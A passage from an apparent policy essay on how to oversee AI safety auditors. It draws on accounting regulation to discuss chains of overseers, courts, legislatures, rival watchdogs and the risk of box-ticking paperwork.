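If the overseer can fail, it also needs a check, and whoever checks it could fail too. Each overseer added to this chain would help less than the one before. In the earlier example, an overseer that catches half of the unsupported audits cuts their share of accepted audits from 20% to about 11%. A second, equally capable overseer would reduce this to about 6%, and a third to about 3%. These figures assume that each overseer makes different mistakes. If all three trained in the same place and missed the same failures, the share would stay at about 11%.

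The chain of overseers has to end with a different kind of check, such as publication, courts, legislatures and rival bodies. None of these is fully reliable, but they don't require another group of experts to certify the previous one.

The overseer can let outsiders judge some of its work by publishing the reasons for its decisions, even when it must leave out a developer's secrets. Kalkar and colleagues also want an independent, published audit of the pooled fund's accounts every year. An ordinary accountant could do this, because checking whether the fund paid the right people doesn't require knowledge of AI.

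Courts can stop an overseer that exceeds its powers. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) reports that three accountants in Southeast Asia sued the PCAOB in November 2026 over its demand that they fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions. Courts are much less useful against an overseer that is too lenient, because an auditor whose poor work went unpunished won't sue and the public usually won't know about it. Lawsuits may therefore push an overseer towards leniency unless the law also lets someone, such as a state attorney general, challenge its failure to act.

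Courts can also hold auditors liable, which leaves less for the overseer to do. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would largely remove this check by giving IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need some protection, since a small auditor could not survive a lawsuit from a large developer over an honest finding. They would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, so careless ones could still be sued.

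Legislatures can hold hearings, change the overseer's powers or replace it. Their involvement also carries risks, since Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB. A fixed review every five years, based on evidence the overseer must publish, would give lawmakers a better basis for decisions than the latest scandal.

A rival body can expose an overseer's failures by finding problems the overseer missed. In August 2026 the SEC announced a new unit to investigate accountants and auditors, according to Bracewell's *The SEC’s Mixed Message* (2026). If this unit proved misconduct in an audit that the PCAOB had inspected and passed, the PCAOB would have to explain why its inspection missed it. For AI, the rivals could be insurers, state attorneys general, foreign regulators or the privately funded watchdog that Brundage and colleagues propose. They would need their own sources, such as whistleblowers or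 insurance claims, because with only the overseer's reports they could do little more than repeat its findings.

### Paperwork and false comfort

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems and records instead of its actual work. He thought organisations respond by producing whatever auditors can easily check, which reassures the public although little has improved. An overseer of AI auditors seems especially open to this criticism, because it would check the records of auditors who themselves check a developer's records.

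Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in rigid standards, which auditors can satisfy by ticking boxes while missing the real risks. Record-keeping also takes time from the audit. An auditor that spends four days of a 25-day audit preparing its file for inspectors has 16% less time to look for flaws. KPMG's revised working papers are an extreme case of effort spent on the record instead of the audit.

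Readers can also end up worse off if they trust the overseer too much. If 20 of every 100 audits were unsupported and the overseer caught only two of them, the chance that an audit it approved was unsupported would still be about 18%. Readers who would otherwise have been cautious would then be more likely to be misled if they took the overseer's approval as proof.

The objection is weaker when the overseer checks the audit work directly. In Gujarat, engineers measured the pollution again, so auditors could not have satisfied them with a tidier file. An overseer of AI safety auditors could therefore demand only the records that support a conclusion, and use the time saved to have a second auditor repeat some of the original tests. It should also regularly give its inspectors files with known deficiencies and publish how many of the deficiencies they find, so that readers know how far to trust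 its approval.

The overseer could look for signs of the problem in its own findings. If most of them are about missing signatures and late forms, and hardly any are about conclusions that the evidence does not support, then either the auditors are very good or the inspectors are checking the wrong things. Repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests would help show which.
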